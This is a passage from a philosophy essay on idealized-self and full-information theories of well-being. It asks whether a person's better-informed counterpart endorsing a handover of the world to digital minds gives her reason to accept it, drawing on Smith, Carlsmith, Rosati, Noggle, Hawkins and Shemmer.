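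Lin (2021), in *Philosopher Spotlight*, argues that subjectivists needn't idealize. (Lin rejects subjectivism, on the grounds that such theories give implausible results about newborn infants.) The pineapple case suggests how a subjectivist might avoid idealizing. We can ask how the ordinary person would feel about pineapple in the life where she eats it, rather than what a better-informed person would want. She would love it, and that could be enough to make it good for her. For Mara, the question is how she would feel about the handover once she was living with it, knowing only what people ordinarily know. She might come round to it, as people do to many things they dreaded, but her idealized self's endorsement doesn't show that she would.

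Sobel's defense of full information seems to me the best available, but it gives the case for replacement only limited support. It justifies giving Mara's idealized self an accurate view of both futures, but not making that self calmer, kinder or more impartial than Mara, because those traits aren't facts about the futures. The defense is also strongest for things she would live through. Mara could in principle learn what it would be like to grow old under digital rule, much as a taster learns what butter pecan is like, but she couldn't learn what a world without people would be like for her, because she wouldn't be there to experience it.

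The endorsement also does not show that her desire was never really for human self-government. Her idealized self may see human self-government exactly as it is, still want it, and want the digital minds' flourishing more. In that case, her desire passes Sobel's test but is outweighed by a stronger desire.

### Advice from someone who makes no mistakes

Michael Smith makes the best case for giving the idealized self authority. Like Railton, he asks it for advice instead of copying it. In his example, which Jurjako retells, an opponent beats me so badly at squash that I want to hit him with my racket. A fully rational version of me would walk over and shake his hand, but if I tried that while furious, I might well hit him. So my rational self would advise me to leave the court politely.

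On Smith's account, what I have reason to do is what I would want myself to do if I were fully rational. I find this hard to dismiss, because someone who asks, "Why should I do what I'd advise if I were making no mistakes?" seems to be asking what is wrong with making mistakes. This idealized self also starts from my beliefs and desires and corrects them, as I try to do whenever I think something over, so it isn't a stranger with purposes of its own.

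The argument depends on what "rational" means. If it means choosing effective means to one's ends and avoiding self-defeating plans, few people would object to listening to their idealized selves, but that kind of rationality is unlikely to turn an opponent of the handover into a supporter. Mara already understands how to get what she wants. Her idealized advisor must have changed what she wants for its own sake in order to endorse the handover, and Mara can ask why she should regard that change as a correction.

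Smith answers that full rationality includes making one's desires coherent and unified, and that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he takes some encouragement from the way moral arguments win agreement over time. If he's right, the desires Mara starts with don't matter much. Every rational advisor would give her the same advice, so she couldn't attribute it to the peculiarities of one procedure.

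Jurjako rejects convergence. On his account, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if, when rational, she would be disposed to do it on the basis of that fact. What she would be disposed to do depends partly on the motives she happens to have. He takes an example from another critic, Yifan Sun, who has a reason to phone his mother when she is expecting the call. Jurjako says the natural explanation for why this is *his* reason is that he cares about her. Someone whose mother had treated them badly for years might have no such reason, without being irrational. Mara's concern for human self-government could be like Sun's concern for his mother.

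Convergence would also need explaining. If people with every sort of starting point would end up agreeing about the handover, one natural explanation is that they had all discovered the same answer, as people do when they add up the same column of figures. Smith could instead say that agreement follows from what rationality is. But the less the verdict depends on a person's starting point, the less it looks like an expression of what Mara in particular cares about.

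### Galaxy Joe

In a 2021 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a general version of the view, on which something is valuable relative to a person if, *and because*, she would value it after some idealization. The "because" excludes cases where idealization only helps her discover a value that already existed. Carlsmith had long found the view attractive. It explains how someone can be wrong about what to value, like a man devoted to an unconscious robot that he mistakes for a puppy.

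Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote its goal, making paperclips, into a slot in its software. We could make Clippy smarter and better informed, then check the slot to confirm that its goal hadn't changed. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such slot. We have a tangle of wants, habits and intuitions, many of them in conflict, and idealization is supposed to turn them into something definite. So we can't test an idealization procedure by checking whether it preserved a person's values, because on this view her values are whatever the procedure produces.

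Full information would also require a far larger mind than ours. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe," a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favorite world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something that no human concept covers. He tells Carlsmith that it's a bit like happiness, or perhaps like abstract jazz, though probably not conscious. He also warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculously serious mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same procedure, but he still can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone wrong.

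An idealized self's authority can be doubted even if that self is not vastly more intelligent than the actual person. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who knows this can regard the book as brainwashing or as an introduction to a more compelling way to live. After reading it she will think it was the latter, but this hardly settles the matter. Or suppose that people who spend time in machines that produce bliss come to regard bliss as the highest good. They may have learned how good it is or acquired an addiction that they now endorse.

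Mara's idealized self could be in this position. If it has vividly shared the experiences of super-beneficiaries, its enthusiasm for them could reflect insight, or it could just be an effect that such experiences have on anyone.

### Choosing the procedure

We need some way to tell good idealization procedures from bad ones. One approach is to choose a procedure without consulting the person's own attitudes. Full information is the obvious candidate, because someone who knows everything has nothing left to learn. But Carlsmith argues that information only helps her get what she wants, and that the harder task is to settle what she wants when her desires conflict. Someone torn between loyalty and fairness may know every fact and still be undecided. The order in which she learns the facts could also change what she concludes. And the procedure becomes strange when applied to other creatures,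 since few people would ask an all-knowing version of a dog whether to put the dog down.

Specifying the idealization procedure in more detail requires value judgments. A theorist might say that the idealized self should be dispassionate, or empathetic, or should consult a parliament of copies of itself. Someone then has to explain why dispassionate judgment is better than passionate judgment, and decide how the parliament votes.

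Another approach is to choose the idealization procedure according to the person's actual attitudes. If Mara trusts careful reflection and distrusts propaganda, her idealization includes careful reflection and excludes propaganda. The procedure is then her own, but she may be as torn about how to reflect as about everything else. This approach also gives her opinions about reflection an odd priority over her other commitments. Carlsmith asks why someone's wish not to be spiteful should automatically defeat her spite, when both are her desires, and the same question arises about a wish to be consistent. Finally, the approach implies that she can't be wrong about the procedure. Suppose Mara approves of a method of reflection, and then learns that it would lead her to give up her hopes for humanity. She might reasonably take this as evidence against the method.

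That suggests using her *idealized* attitudes to choose the procedure, which is circular because we need a procedure to find out what those attitudes are. We could require only that anyone who goes through the procedure approves of having done so, but Carlsmith thinks this requirement is far too easy to meet. If I could brainwash you into wanting nothing but paperclips, I could probably do it in a way that left you grateful. You would believe the brainwashing had shown you how important paperclips are. So even if Mara's idealized self approves of how it came to favor the handover, that approval adds nothing to the case for the handover.

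Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. If ten copies of Mara think for a thousand years, and another ten review every step, we can still ask why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a million years. In practice people have to stop somewhere, but this procedure is supposed to define what is valuable for her, so an arbitrary stopping point makes that arbitrary too.

Carlsmith considers two ways of living with this problem. Most reasonable procedures might converge, or they might at least agree on enough to be useful. If none of his plausible idealized selves wants to spend its life eating bricks, then eating bricks is a mistake for him, however much they disagree about other things. One reader of the essay replied that hoping for convergence is risky for people who already have firm convictions. Someone with no settled values has little to lose by deferring to a long process of reflection,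 but Mara could lose something she thinks is worth fighting for, in exchange for the possibly arbitrary output of a process she doesn't understand.

Carlsmith concludes that a person can't only obey. If someone who always does what her idealized self would do ever became that self, her only answer to the question of what to do would be "whatever I would do". At some point she has to choose without a further standard to conform to. Carlsmith mentions a friend who was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend can reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact for him to respond to. "Your counterfactual self does not bind you", he writes. Idealized selves can still be advisors, including very good ones (he imagines consulting a whole civilization of ghostly copies), but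 the person decides how far to trust them.

I think this is right about procedures that remake a person's ends, but less convincing about ordinary mistakes. The guest with the poisoned juice can't sensibly say that her informed self doesn't bind her, since that self differs from her only in knowing what is in the glass. The freedom Carlsmith describes applies only after mistakes of this kind have been corrected.

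### What the dilemma means for replacement

Suppose there are independent reasons for replacement, and Mara's idealized self has detected them. Then those reasons justify the handover, and her idealized self's verdict adds no further justification. Similarly, penicillin cures an infection because of what it does to bacteria, whether or not a doctor recommends it. If the greater welfare of digital minds is a reason for Mara to give way, it was one before her idealized self considered the matter. A defender of replacement who relies on such reasons has to argue for them directly, as Shiller does with his principle of beneficence, and can't claim that Mara's own deeper will has already settled the question.

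*Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) makes a similar argument about a narrower question. It argues that AI should be trained to be accurate, not to match people's preferences. Kazeev and Phan consider it an improvement to ask people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs were false, but they object that this still makes accuracy depend on preferences rather than on reality. They would measure accuracy with forecasting scores and calibration benchmarks. If the reasons for replacing humanity are independent facts, then by the same logic we should examine those facts, not what anyone would want. However, there is no forecasting score for whether humanity should allow itself to be replaced.

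If the idealized self's verdict instead creates the reason, then what Mara has reason to do depends on which procedure idealizes her. One idealized Mara might learn all the facts about both futures, reflect for a year, and still oppose the handover. Another might spend ten thousand subjective years among digital minds and favor it. A defender of replacement has to explain to the actual Mara why she should defer to the second rather than the first. Telling her that she would agree if she had been through the second procedure doesn't explain this, since the same is true of the paperclip procedure.

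The explanation has to start from something she already accepts. She probably accepts that she should change her mind when she has her facts wrong, and Sobel's rationale builds on that. If she opposes the handover because she thinks the digital minds feel nothing, and in fact they do feel, she has a reason by her own standards to reconsider. If she has no false beliefs about them and simply cares more about people, the defender needs a different argument, and I don't see one that she is bound to accept.

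### How good is the verdict as evidence?

An idealized self's verdict can be evidence of what a person has reason to do without creating those reasons. Even Carlsmith would listen to a wise advisor, and it would be odd if Mara learned that a much better-informed version of herself favors the handover and didn't doubt her own view at all.

How much it should shake her depends on how likely the endorsement would have been if there were no good reason for the handover. Suppose she starts out 10 percent confident that she has sufficient reason to accept it. Suppose too that her idealized self would endorse it 90 percent of the time if she had such a reason and 10 percent of the time if she didn't. On learning of the endorsement, her confidence should be

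(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

That is a large change, but the same calculation gives only about 14 percent if the idealized self would endorse the handover 60 percent of the time even without good reason. If it would endorse the handover 90 percent of the time with or without good reason, her confidence stays at 10 percent.

So the important figure is the rate of false endorsements, which is very hard to estimate. We trust a watch because we can compare it with other clocks, but we have no independent record of the right answers about ultimate values to compare with an idealized self's verdicts. We could test the idealized self on physics and arithmetic, and it would do very well, but so would galaxy Joe, and we still wouldn't know whether to build his mirrors.

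The rate would clearly be higher if the designers tried several procedures and kept the one that favored replacement, since the endorsement would then be evidence about the designers' preferences. It would also be higher if Mara's idealized self had lived through digital lives in vivid detail but knew human ones mainly from statistics, or if the digital minds, who stand to gain the world, helped run the procedure. Carlsmith discusses a useful check, which is to ask whether the same process could have persuaded someone of the opposite conclusion. A process that can persuade people of anything provides no evidence for the particular conclusion they reach.

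Agreement among many people's idealized selves could make the evidence much stronger if their endorsements were independent. If each were also as reliable as in the first calculation, two would take Mara from 10 percent to 90 percent, and three to nearly 99. But the selves have all been through the same procedure. If it makes all of them overvalue intense pleasure, a billion endorsements may be little better evidence than one. Agreement between selves produced by very different procedures would be stronger evidence.

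It also matters whether the idealized self can explain its verdict. If it gives Mara an argument she can follow, she can assess the argument instead of taking the conclusion on trust, though she still learns something from the fact that a better reasoner found no flaw in it. If, like galaxy Joe, it can tell her only that she wouldn't understand, she has only its reliability to go on, and she can't check that.

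## Can something be good for a person who could never care about it?

Suppose Mara decides that her idealized self is reliable after all. She learns that it favors the handover and believes it has made no mistake, but she still doesn't care about the handover. According to the alienation objection, the handover can't be good for her if she couldn't come to care about it, no matter how strongly a better-informed version of her approves.

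### Rosati's requirement

Railton accepts the thought behind this objection, although his theory is one of its main targets. In "Facts and Values" he writes that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with what that person would find at least somewhat attractive if rational and aware. He calls a view without this connection "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

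Railton's condition "if he were rational and aware" gives Mara little protection, because her idealized self is as rational and aware as anyone could be and finds the handover attractive. Railton can't simply drop the condition, because then Lonnie's distaste for clear fluids would count against drinking them. But something that would appeal to Mara if she were a very different person may not be connected to Mara as she is.

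Connie Rosati asked for a closer connection in two papers of 1995 and 1996. She relied on the notion of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of the earlier paper, a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, adds that these are the conditions most of us are in most of the time, when we aren't asleep, drunk, delusional or depressed. As Hawkins states Rosati's requirement, something is good for Mara only if both of these hold:

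1. If Mara were in ideal conditions for judging her own good, and thought about her actual self's situation as someone about to step into it, she would want this thing for her actual self.
2. In ordinary optimal conditions, Mara cares about what she would want in those ideal conditions.

Rosati calls this two-tier internalism. Internalism is the view that a person's good must connect with what she is able to care about. The two-tier version requires that, on an ordinary calm day, Mara care what her ideally placed self would want, so that learning that self's opinion would move her at least a little. She doesn't have to see for herself what is good about the handover.

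Mara probably respects an idealization that only corrects her factual errors, but she may not care at all what she would want after ten thousand subjective years among digital minds. So a theorist can't satisfy Rosati just by making the idealized self better informed and more intelligent, since each improvement may give the actual Mara less reason to listen to that self.

### Feelings the actual person doesn't have

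Rosati argues that a person might stop caring what a better-informed version of herself wants because some facts can't be fully understood without feeling something. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how uncomfortable this makes them, her idealized self has to empathize with them. If the actual woman has no empathy, the wishes of this empathetic advisor may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to.

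Mara's idealized self may likewise love digital lives because they offer pleasures that no human brain can produce, and no amount of reading will let Mara feel those pleasures.

The pie isn't a very good example against Railton, because his idealized self gives advice and would allow for a dislike of chocolate, just as Shemmer's allows for an untrained palate. It would also count Mara's coldness towards the handover as a disadvantage to her. The tactless woman is a better example. Her advisor could want her to be gentler for her own sake, because close friendships would be good for her, and she might still not see the point.

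Norlin calls it an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their ideal advisors wanted. He also observes that Rosati's target is quite narrow. She objects to an advisor who knows everything there is to know, and might accept one who knows everything the person herself is *capable* of knowing. For Mara, this would be someone who had read all the research on digital minds and talked to thousands of them, but had felt only what a human being can feel. It is much less obvious that this advisor would endorse the handover. (Rosati also argues that the all-knowing advisor is incoherent, which is a separate problem.)

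### When the idealized self is no longer her

Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes the sensible steps that lead philosophers to such a strange advisor. Philosophers first correct false beliefs, since someone may want a wrench only because he wrongly thinks it will do the job, and then add missing information and experience. But some tastes take training, and some rewarding lives, such as a comedian's or a parent's, require someone less shy or more patient.

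A theorist can't pick out the right character traits without making a value judgment, so a neutral idealized self would have to consider every option from the point of view of every kind of person she could become.

Noggle imagines that he could become either a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi. If his idealized self has to consult both, then the neo-Nazi's desires help determine what is good for Noggle, even though he would be disgusted by that future self. Noggle says that critics, including Don Loeb in "Full-Information Theories of Individual Good", ask how anyone's well-being could consist in satisfying the desires of an almost godlike being. The philosopher Mark Johnston thinks a person can coherently reply "So what?" when she learns that an ideal observer disagrees with her.

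Noggle blames a false comparison with knowledge. The truth is the same for everyone, so it makes sense to remove whatever is peculiar to one person's view of it. But what makes one person well off may do nothing for another. If theorists remove everything peculiar to Mara, they are no longer asking what is good for her.

His solution is to limit idealization to changes that preserve a person's integrity, meaning the concerns and attitudes that make her who she is psychologically. He pictures her beliefs and desires as a web. The core consists of general commitments around which she has organized her life, such as honesty, a political cause or raising a family. Whims and desires for particular things lie at the edge. Replacing the core would make her a different person, but correcting the edge serves the core, since someone with mistaken beliefs about wrenches will fail at whatever she needed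 the wrench for.

Mara may want human doctors because she thinks digital ones make more mistakes. If they don't, we can correct that desire and she'll thank us. Her wish that humans run their own affairs is different if she has built her career, friendships and hopes for her grandchildren around it. An idealized self without that wish would be as different from Mara as the monk is from Noggle.

Mara could still learn something from her idealized self's advice. Noggle compares asking what is good for a person to asking for a good move in a game of chess, and asking what kind of person to be to asking whether to play chess at all. Both are reasonable questions. But if Mara's idealized self recommends becoming someone who would welcome the handover, it is answering the second question, like someone who is asked for a good chess move and suggests playing checkers instead.

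Noggle admits that there is no sharp line between core and edge. A more serious worry is that his theory seems to protect mistakes once people have built enough of their lives on them. If a man has followed a fraudulent guru for forty years, his devotion to the guru is part of his core. It would be odd if the truth about the fraud had been relevant to his good in the first week but no longer was. Noggle could reply that the man follows the guru out of some deeper desire, perhaps for wisdom, and that exposing the fraud serves that desire, but that will be true of only some followers.

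The commitments in a person's core can also conflict with each other. Rosati described a devotee of Ayn Rand whose creed makes him rude and dogmatic, and who longs for the friends he loses because of it. Noggle calls him Randy and thinks he may have to give up one of the two commitments, using the rest of his values to decide which. Mara could be in Randy's position if she is as deeply committed to helping whoever can suffer as she is to human self-government. Her idealized self could then appeal to a commitment she already has.

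Noggle takes some of these ideas from Bernard Williams, who argued in "Persons, Character and Morality" that certain projects give a person her reason to go on living. Williams concluded that it can be unreasonable to expect someone to give up such a project for the sake of the impartially best world, since without it she would have no interest in being in that world. If human self-government is a project of this kind for Mara, the small-share version of replacement makes her rich in a world she has no reason to stay in. But few people live for only one thing, and Mara may also have a sister and a garden, neither of which the handover need affect.

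### Goods that Mara could learn to value

Rosati can explain how pineapple could be good for someone who has never tasted it, since that person, when calm, presumably cares what she would want if she had. But people also come to love cities, jobs and stepchildren that they dreaded, and some changes are even larger. Hawkins argues that we shouldn't require people to care in advance about the results of such changes.

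Hawkins distinguishes goods a person already has from goods she could have. Suppose Samia writes for a newspaper, but writing gives her no pleasure, leaves her drained, and seems to her to have no value beyond the salary. It is very hard to believe that writing is intrinsically good for her *now*. Hawkins therefore proposes that something a person is aware of can be intrinsically good for her at a given time only if she responds positively to it then or has a continuing attachment to it. If she isn't aware of it, it must be true that she would have responded positively had she known.

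This condition doesn't apply to choices. Maria, for example, would thrive as a writer if she could get through the excruciating first years, and persevering is a good choice for her even while she gets nothing out of it. If Hawkins is right, Mara only has to respond well to what the handover brings her, and doesn't have to care about it today.

Hawkins also doubts that Rosati's requirement can be met. Actual people disagree about which conditions would make their judgment authoritative. A religious ascetic might trust prayer and have no interest in what she would want if she knew every fact. There may be no conditions that reliably reveal each person's good and that everyone respects. Sarch (2010), in *Internalism about a person's good*, rejects the whole approach, arguing that all five of Rosati's arguments for internalism fail and that no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with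 the two-tier version.

Because Hawkins thinks a life is as good as the sum of the goods in it, we can put rough numbers on Mara's case. Suppose she has forty years left and each is worth 2 to her under human rule, for a total of 80. In the small-share version, she mourns for *t* years that are worth nothing to her, then comes round and enjoys years worth 3. Her total is

3 × (40 − *t*),

which is more than 80 only if *t* is less than about 13. If she mourns for ten years she ends up with 90, and if she mourns for twenty, with 60. So the small-share version could be good for someone who can't see anything in it now, and the alienation objection doesn't rule this out. But it depends on how quickly she would adapt, which her idealized self's endorsement alone doesn't tell us.

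### Goods that only an altered Mara could value

The digital minds could shorten the mourning by altering Mara's brain. Hawkins discusses an artist, Martha, who has recurrent depression. A drug would cure her depression, but it would also change her personality slightly and make her much less creative. In return, she could have healthy relationships and succeed at other things. Hawkins thinks that if the medicated life contains the most good overall, Martha has most reason to take the drug, even if knowing all this doesn't motivate her at all. Noggle would presumably reply that Martha is choosing which self to be.

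Hawkins's view is plausible for Martha partly because depression makes her miserable, and she would be glad to lose it if she could keep her art. Mara isn't ill, so a treatment that made her love digital rule would only remove her disagreement with it. Hawkins doesn't have to conclude that this treatment would be good for Mara, because on Hawkins's account a positive response is necessary for something to be good for a person but may not be enough.

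A similar question comes up when families make decisions for relatives with dementia. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, asks whether they should consider the values a relative has lost or only how she sees things now. If a devout vegetarian forgets her principles and enjoys eating ham, it's not clear that her enjoyment settles what is good for her. If her old values still count, altered Mara's contentment doesn't settle what is good for her either.

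A defender of replacement might compare the actual Mara to a seven-year-old boy who thinks romance is disgusting and school a waste of time. No amount of calm reflection will get him to care about the adult life his parents have in mind, but school is still good for him. This is a fair objection to the view that a person must be able to care, as she is now, about whatever is good for her. But the boy will grow up, and his schooling will benefit him in a life that he will live and care about. If he were going to die at ten, saving for his university education would do him no good. Mara isn't going to grow into her idealized self, and she has settled commitments of her own, which a seven-year-old mostly doesn't.

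Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full-information theories against Rosati. Rosati objected that these theories identify a person with her current motives, and so can't deal properly with questions about what kind of person to be, because her ideals may conflict with her motives. Beaulieu answers that her ideals are among her motives, which seems right. Buss quotes Jay Wallace's remark that our most important projects seem to make claims on us, so that a friend or a baseball fan simply has to do certain things, and ideals that work this way obviously move people.

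This reply helps Mara at least as much as it helps her opponents, since her ideal of a self-governing humanity must now be included in the idealization along with everything else. Beaulieu also argues that becoming fully informed would change a person for the better, so the changes don't undermine the authority of her informed judgments. But Beaulieu needs a standard for what counts as better. If the idealized self sets the standard, the argument is circular. If Mara's present values set it, losing her deepest commitment hardly seems like an improvement. Beaulieu could appeal to a standard independent of both, but then we could use it to assess the handover directly.

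### Outcomes in which no Mara remains

In the extinction version, Mara can learn to enjoy the years she lives under digital care, but not the world without people, which comes after her death. In the forty-year calculation, nothing after year forty adds to her total, not even a million years of digital bliss. Hawkins's provision for things a person doesn't know about doesn't change this, because it concerns how she would have responded at the time if she had known, and she is dead by then.

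The comparison with children also fails here, for the same reason that the university fund is useless to the boy who dies at ten. Beaulieu's defense concerns changes to a person's motives, and a dead person has no motives to change. Even if Mara were altered to adore the digital minds, she would gain nothing from their flourishing after her death, unless people can benefit after death from the success of something they worked for.

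Objective-list theorists can simply deny that a person's good has to engage her. Hawkins quotes Shelly Kagan on the drawback, which is that someone could be "extremely well-off" while finding no appeal in any of the goods on the list and being "utterly miserable". Kagan explores a version on which objective goods benefit only those who enjoy them. Against this, Dale Dorsey argued in 2017 that we shouldn't accept internalism just because it is intuitive, since many intuitions point the other way. Lin's newborn infants are one source of them. (Hawkins thinks Dorsey overstates this, because people who find internalism compelling rarely feel the pull of the counterexamples.)

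Even if Dorsey's demand can't be met and internalism is false, objective goods still have to be in Mara's life to be good for her. If two digital minds become friends a century after her death, their friendship isn't part of her life. An objective theorist could count moral virtue as a good and say that Mara would benefit from stepping aside graciously, but she would have to do it willingly, and she would receive the benefit while she was alive. Her removal might also spare her something worse, such as years of pain, but that has nothing to do with how well the digital minds fare.

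One could go further and give up on welfare altogether. *Alienation and meta ethics* considers versions of moral realism on which what we should do might be alien to everything humans care about. For example, there might be an overriding imperative to maximize the amount of helium, which wouldn't move even people who fully understood it. On such a view, humanity could be morally required to disappear even if no one could ever care about the reason. This reply still holds if Mara is removed, but it no longer supports the claim that replacement is good for her, just as nobody would think the extra helium was good for them.

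The alienation objection doesn't show that extinction would be bad for Mara either. If she can't benefit from what happens after her death because she can't respond to it, it's hard to see how it could harm her. She may have to say she opposes extinction because she cares about people, and she would probably have given that reason anyway.

In "The Human Prejudice", Williams imagines benevolent, well-informed aliens who conclude that things will never get better in this part of the universe until humans are gone. An ideal observer who cared equally about every creature might agree with them. Williams suggests that if an adviser sided with the aliens, we could still ask, "Whose side are you on?" This question casts doubt on whether anyone could offer human beings the observer's verdict as a reason for them to go.

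People can have reasons to accept their own deaths. In Overvold's example, a father dies to pay for his sons' education because he loves them. Tomas spent his career preparing for the handover, so someone could likewise give him a reason to make way for the digital minds. Mara has no such attachment to the digital minds, so telling her how the world looks to an impartial observer doesn't yet give her a reason she could act on. The same is true if her idealized self has become that observer, even though it started out as Mara.

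The digital minds might do better to make their case to Mara directly. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that future AI systems could in principle be persons in John Rawls's political sense, even if they could not feel anything. They would then be sources of valid claims in their own right, although humans might not owe them the same things they owe each other. If a digital person asked Mara for a share of the world, she would have to take its claim seriously, whatever her idealized self thought. But she could make claims in return, which the digital person would also have to take seriously.

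## Would an idealized self still care about the actual person?

An ideal advisor theory works only if the advisor wishes the actual person well. The advisor is usually defined as fully informed and good at reasoning, which doesn't guarantee goodwill. These traits would help Mara's idealized self get whatever it wants for her, but they don't ensure that it wants someone as limited as Mara to go on living, or that it cares what happens to her.

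### Better off dead

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that the full-information approach is unworkable. One of his objections is that an idealized self that has known lives far better than any open to the actual person might see her life as we would see our own after severe brain damage. Many people say they would rather die than live like that, so the idealized self might decide that the actual person would be better off dead, even though her life is going well by any ordinary standard.

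Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, who posts as crazy88, considered whether this objection also threatens coherent extrapolated volition. Their summary compares the actual person's condition to "severe mental damage" after an accident. They worry that the idealized self may advise death in response to how far the actual person's life falls below its own, rather than how good or bad her life is. They don't find advice to die absurd in itself, since death is sometimes better for someone than continuing to live.

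Suppose the idealized self's welfare is 10,000, Mara's is 80, and being dead counts as 0. Mara's life is better than death by 80. That difference stays the same if the idealized self measures both options against its own welfare, since her life is a drop of 9,920 and death is a drop of 10,000. It would conclude that she is better off dead only if it scored her life as minus 9,920 but still counted death as 0. People plausibly make a similar mistake. They tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and they can imagine living with a loss more easily than not existing.

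A defender could call this attitude a mistake in reasoning, which an idealized self by definition wouldn't make. But Railton's idealization corrects errors about facts and about means to ends, and a horror of living in a reduced condition need not involve either. The idealized self might know exactly how contented Mara is and still find the thought of being her unbearable.

The idealized self might also want to raise Mara to its own level instead of letting her die, which would be kinder. But that depends on the alternatives. If engineers can raise a human mind that far, they can perhaps build a new mind of the same quality with fewer resources, and an idealized self that mainly cares about quality would have no reason to raise Mara instead.

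### Why this matters more for replacement

A low opinion of human life does little harm in most of the cases that philosophers use to introduce these theories. Railton's dehydrated traveller, Lonnie, has to choose between milk and clear fluids. Suppose his idealized self thinks so little of ordinary lives that it marks down each option by some amount *c*. If the options are worth *a* and *b* to Lonnie, the difference between them is

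(*a* − *c*) − (*b* − *c*) = *a* − *b*.

If Lonnie's idealized self places a low value on ordinary human life, that lowers its assessment of both options equally, because Lonnie goes on living such a life whichever he drinks. His idealized self can therefore still give him good advice about which drink to choose.

In the extinction version of replacement, the markdown doesn't cancel, because only one of the two futures has people in it. Suppose each future human life would be worth 80 to the person living it. The idealized self values that life at 80 − *c*, so once *c* exceeds 80, it counts every additional human life as making the future worse. If *c* is 100, a billion good lives count as a loss of 20 billion. The idealized self would then endorse replacement to prevent those lives, even if the digital minds gained nothing. It could do so without considering what Mara would lose.

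Mara lives out her life either way, so the markdown largely cancels out for her own years. But it does affect how the idealized self regards the things she hopes for. If human lives are barely worth having, she loses little by having no great-grandchildren. If humans are hopelessly limited, their wish to run their own affairs may look like the youngest pupils wanting to run the school. The small-share version therefore has the same problem, even though it leaves people alive.

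### Three idealized selves with the same answer

An idealized self could have contempt for Mara's life, be indifferent to it, or care about her but judge her life by its own standards. Any of these could lead it to endorse the handover. In the earlier example, Mara's welfare is 80 if humans keep the world and 30 if they hand it over. With those figures, an idealized self that measures her welfare correctly and gives it full weight endorses the handover only if *w*, the weight it gives the digital being's welfare, is above 0.05.

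Contempt changes this by making a world under human control seem bad in itself. If the idealized self subtracts 60 from that option, its value falls from 80 to 20, and ceding scores higher with *w* at zero. Such contempt needn't involve any false belief. Shemmer imagines a gay man whose idealized self has tried a heterosexual relationship and become a homophobe as a result. This advisor knows that marrying a woman wouldn't benefit the man, so he doesn't recommend it. But the man's desires disgust him, so he still wants the man to start changing them.

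An indifferent idealized self has nothing against Mara but cares very little about her losses. If it gives her welfare a thousandth of the normal weight, it counts her loss of 50 as 0.05 and endorses ceding whenever *w* is above 0.00005. It may still have wishes about what she does. Shemmer describes a man, John, who wants his neighbor to clean their shared path more often because it would benefit him. Similarly, an idealized self devoted to digital minds could want Mara to step aside because it would benefit them.

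An idealized self that cares about Mara but applies its own standards is harder to spot, because it sincerely wants her to do well. Suppose it sees little value in self-government and a great deal in living near minds that make extraordinary art. It might score her life at 5 under human rule and 20 under digital rule, a gain of 15, when she actually loses 50. It would then favor ceding with *w* at zero and say this was for her sake.

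Supposing that the digital minds would gain nothing from the handover only partly tests whether an endorsement reflects Mara's own interests. It exposes the indifferent self, which would no longer have any reason to cede the world. But the contemptuous self would still favor the handover, and so would the self that misjudges what is good for Mara. To tell these two apart, we could ask them to choose between extinction and a small human share that takes nothing from the digital minds. The contemptuous self would still prefer extinction. The mistaken self would let humans keep their share, and might want Mara to spend hers on art classes.

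### Advising the person as she is

On Railton's account, the idealized self advises the actual person as she is. This requirement doesn't stop the idealized self from feeling contempt for her, and may provoke it, because imagining itself in Mara's condition is what horrifies it.

One repair in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* has the idealized self suppose that it has always been Mara, so it no longer imagines a terrible decline. But we still have to decide how much it remembers while supposing this. If it remembers the better lives vividly, Mara's may still seem miserable by comparison. If it forgets them and takes on all of Mara's opinions, it will oppose the handover, as she does, and consulting it is pointless. It could instead keep its knowledge and judge by Mara's aims, but then it is telling her how to get what she already wants, which the handover doesn't give her.

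Shemmer thinks the advice version tacitly relies on the idealized self's goodwill. Its defenders hope that a person will feel kindly towards a hypothetical counterpart of herself, but full information and instrumental rationality don't make anyone kind. They also can't simply stipulate that the idealized self is benevolent, because being benevolent towards someone means aiming at her well-being, which the theory was supposed to define.

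Shemmer therefore tries a different requirement. The idealized self may want something for the actual person only if it could justify the advice to her, or at least to someone she has good reason to trust. Mara would be fairly safe under this rule. She couldn't accept "Your kind of life disgusts me" as a justification, or a report of digital bliss unconnected to anything she wants.

The rule also excludes some good advice. Shemmer imagines a person who has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and an idealized self that has tried vanilla and loves it. On his account, the idealized self's delight explains why it prefers vanilla but doesn't justify the actual person in wanting it, because nothing she already wants depends on which flavor she eats. So the idealized self can't recommend vanilla, even if she would love it too. Shemmer concludes that the version of Railton's theory that survives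 his requirements conflicts with ordinary ideas about well-being. One could relax the rule to allow appeals to what the actual person would enjoy. The idealized self could then recommend vanilla, and the rule would still exclude recommendations based on contempt. But this change assumes that enjoyment is good for her, which desire theorists had hoped to explain.

### A parliament of Maras

Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest a different repair for coherent extrapolated volition, inspired by an idea of Nick Bostrom's. An AI would simulate many versions of the person instead of one idealized self, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would form a parliament to vote and trade votes. Muehlhauser and Williamson think this avoids Sobel's other objections, which concern how one mind could compare many lives, but they concede that the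 better-off-dead objection "plausibly retains its initial force".

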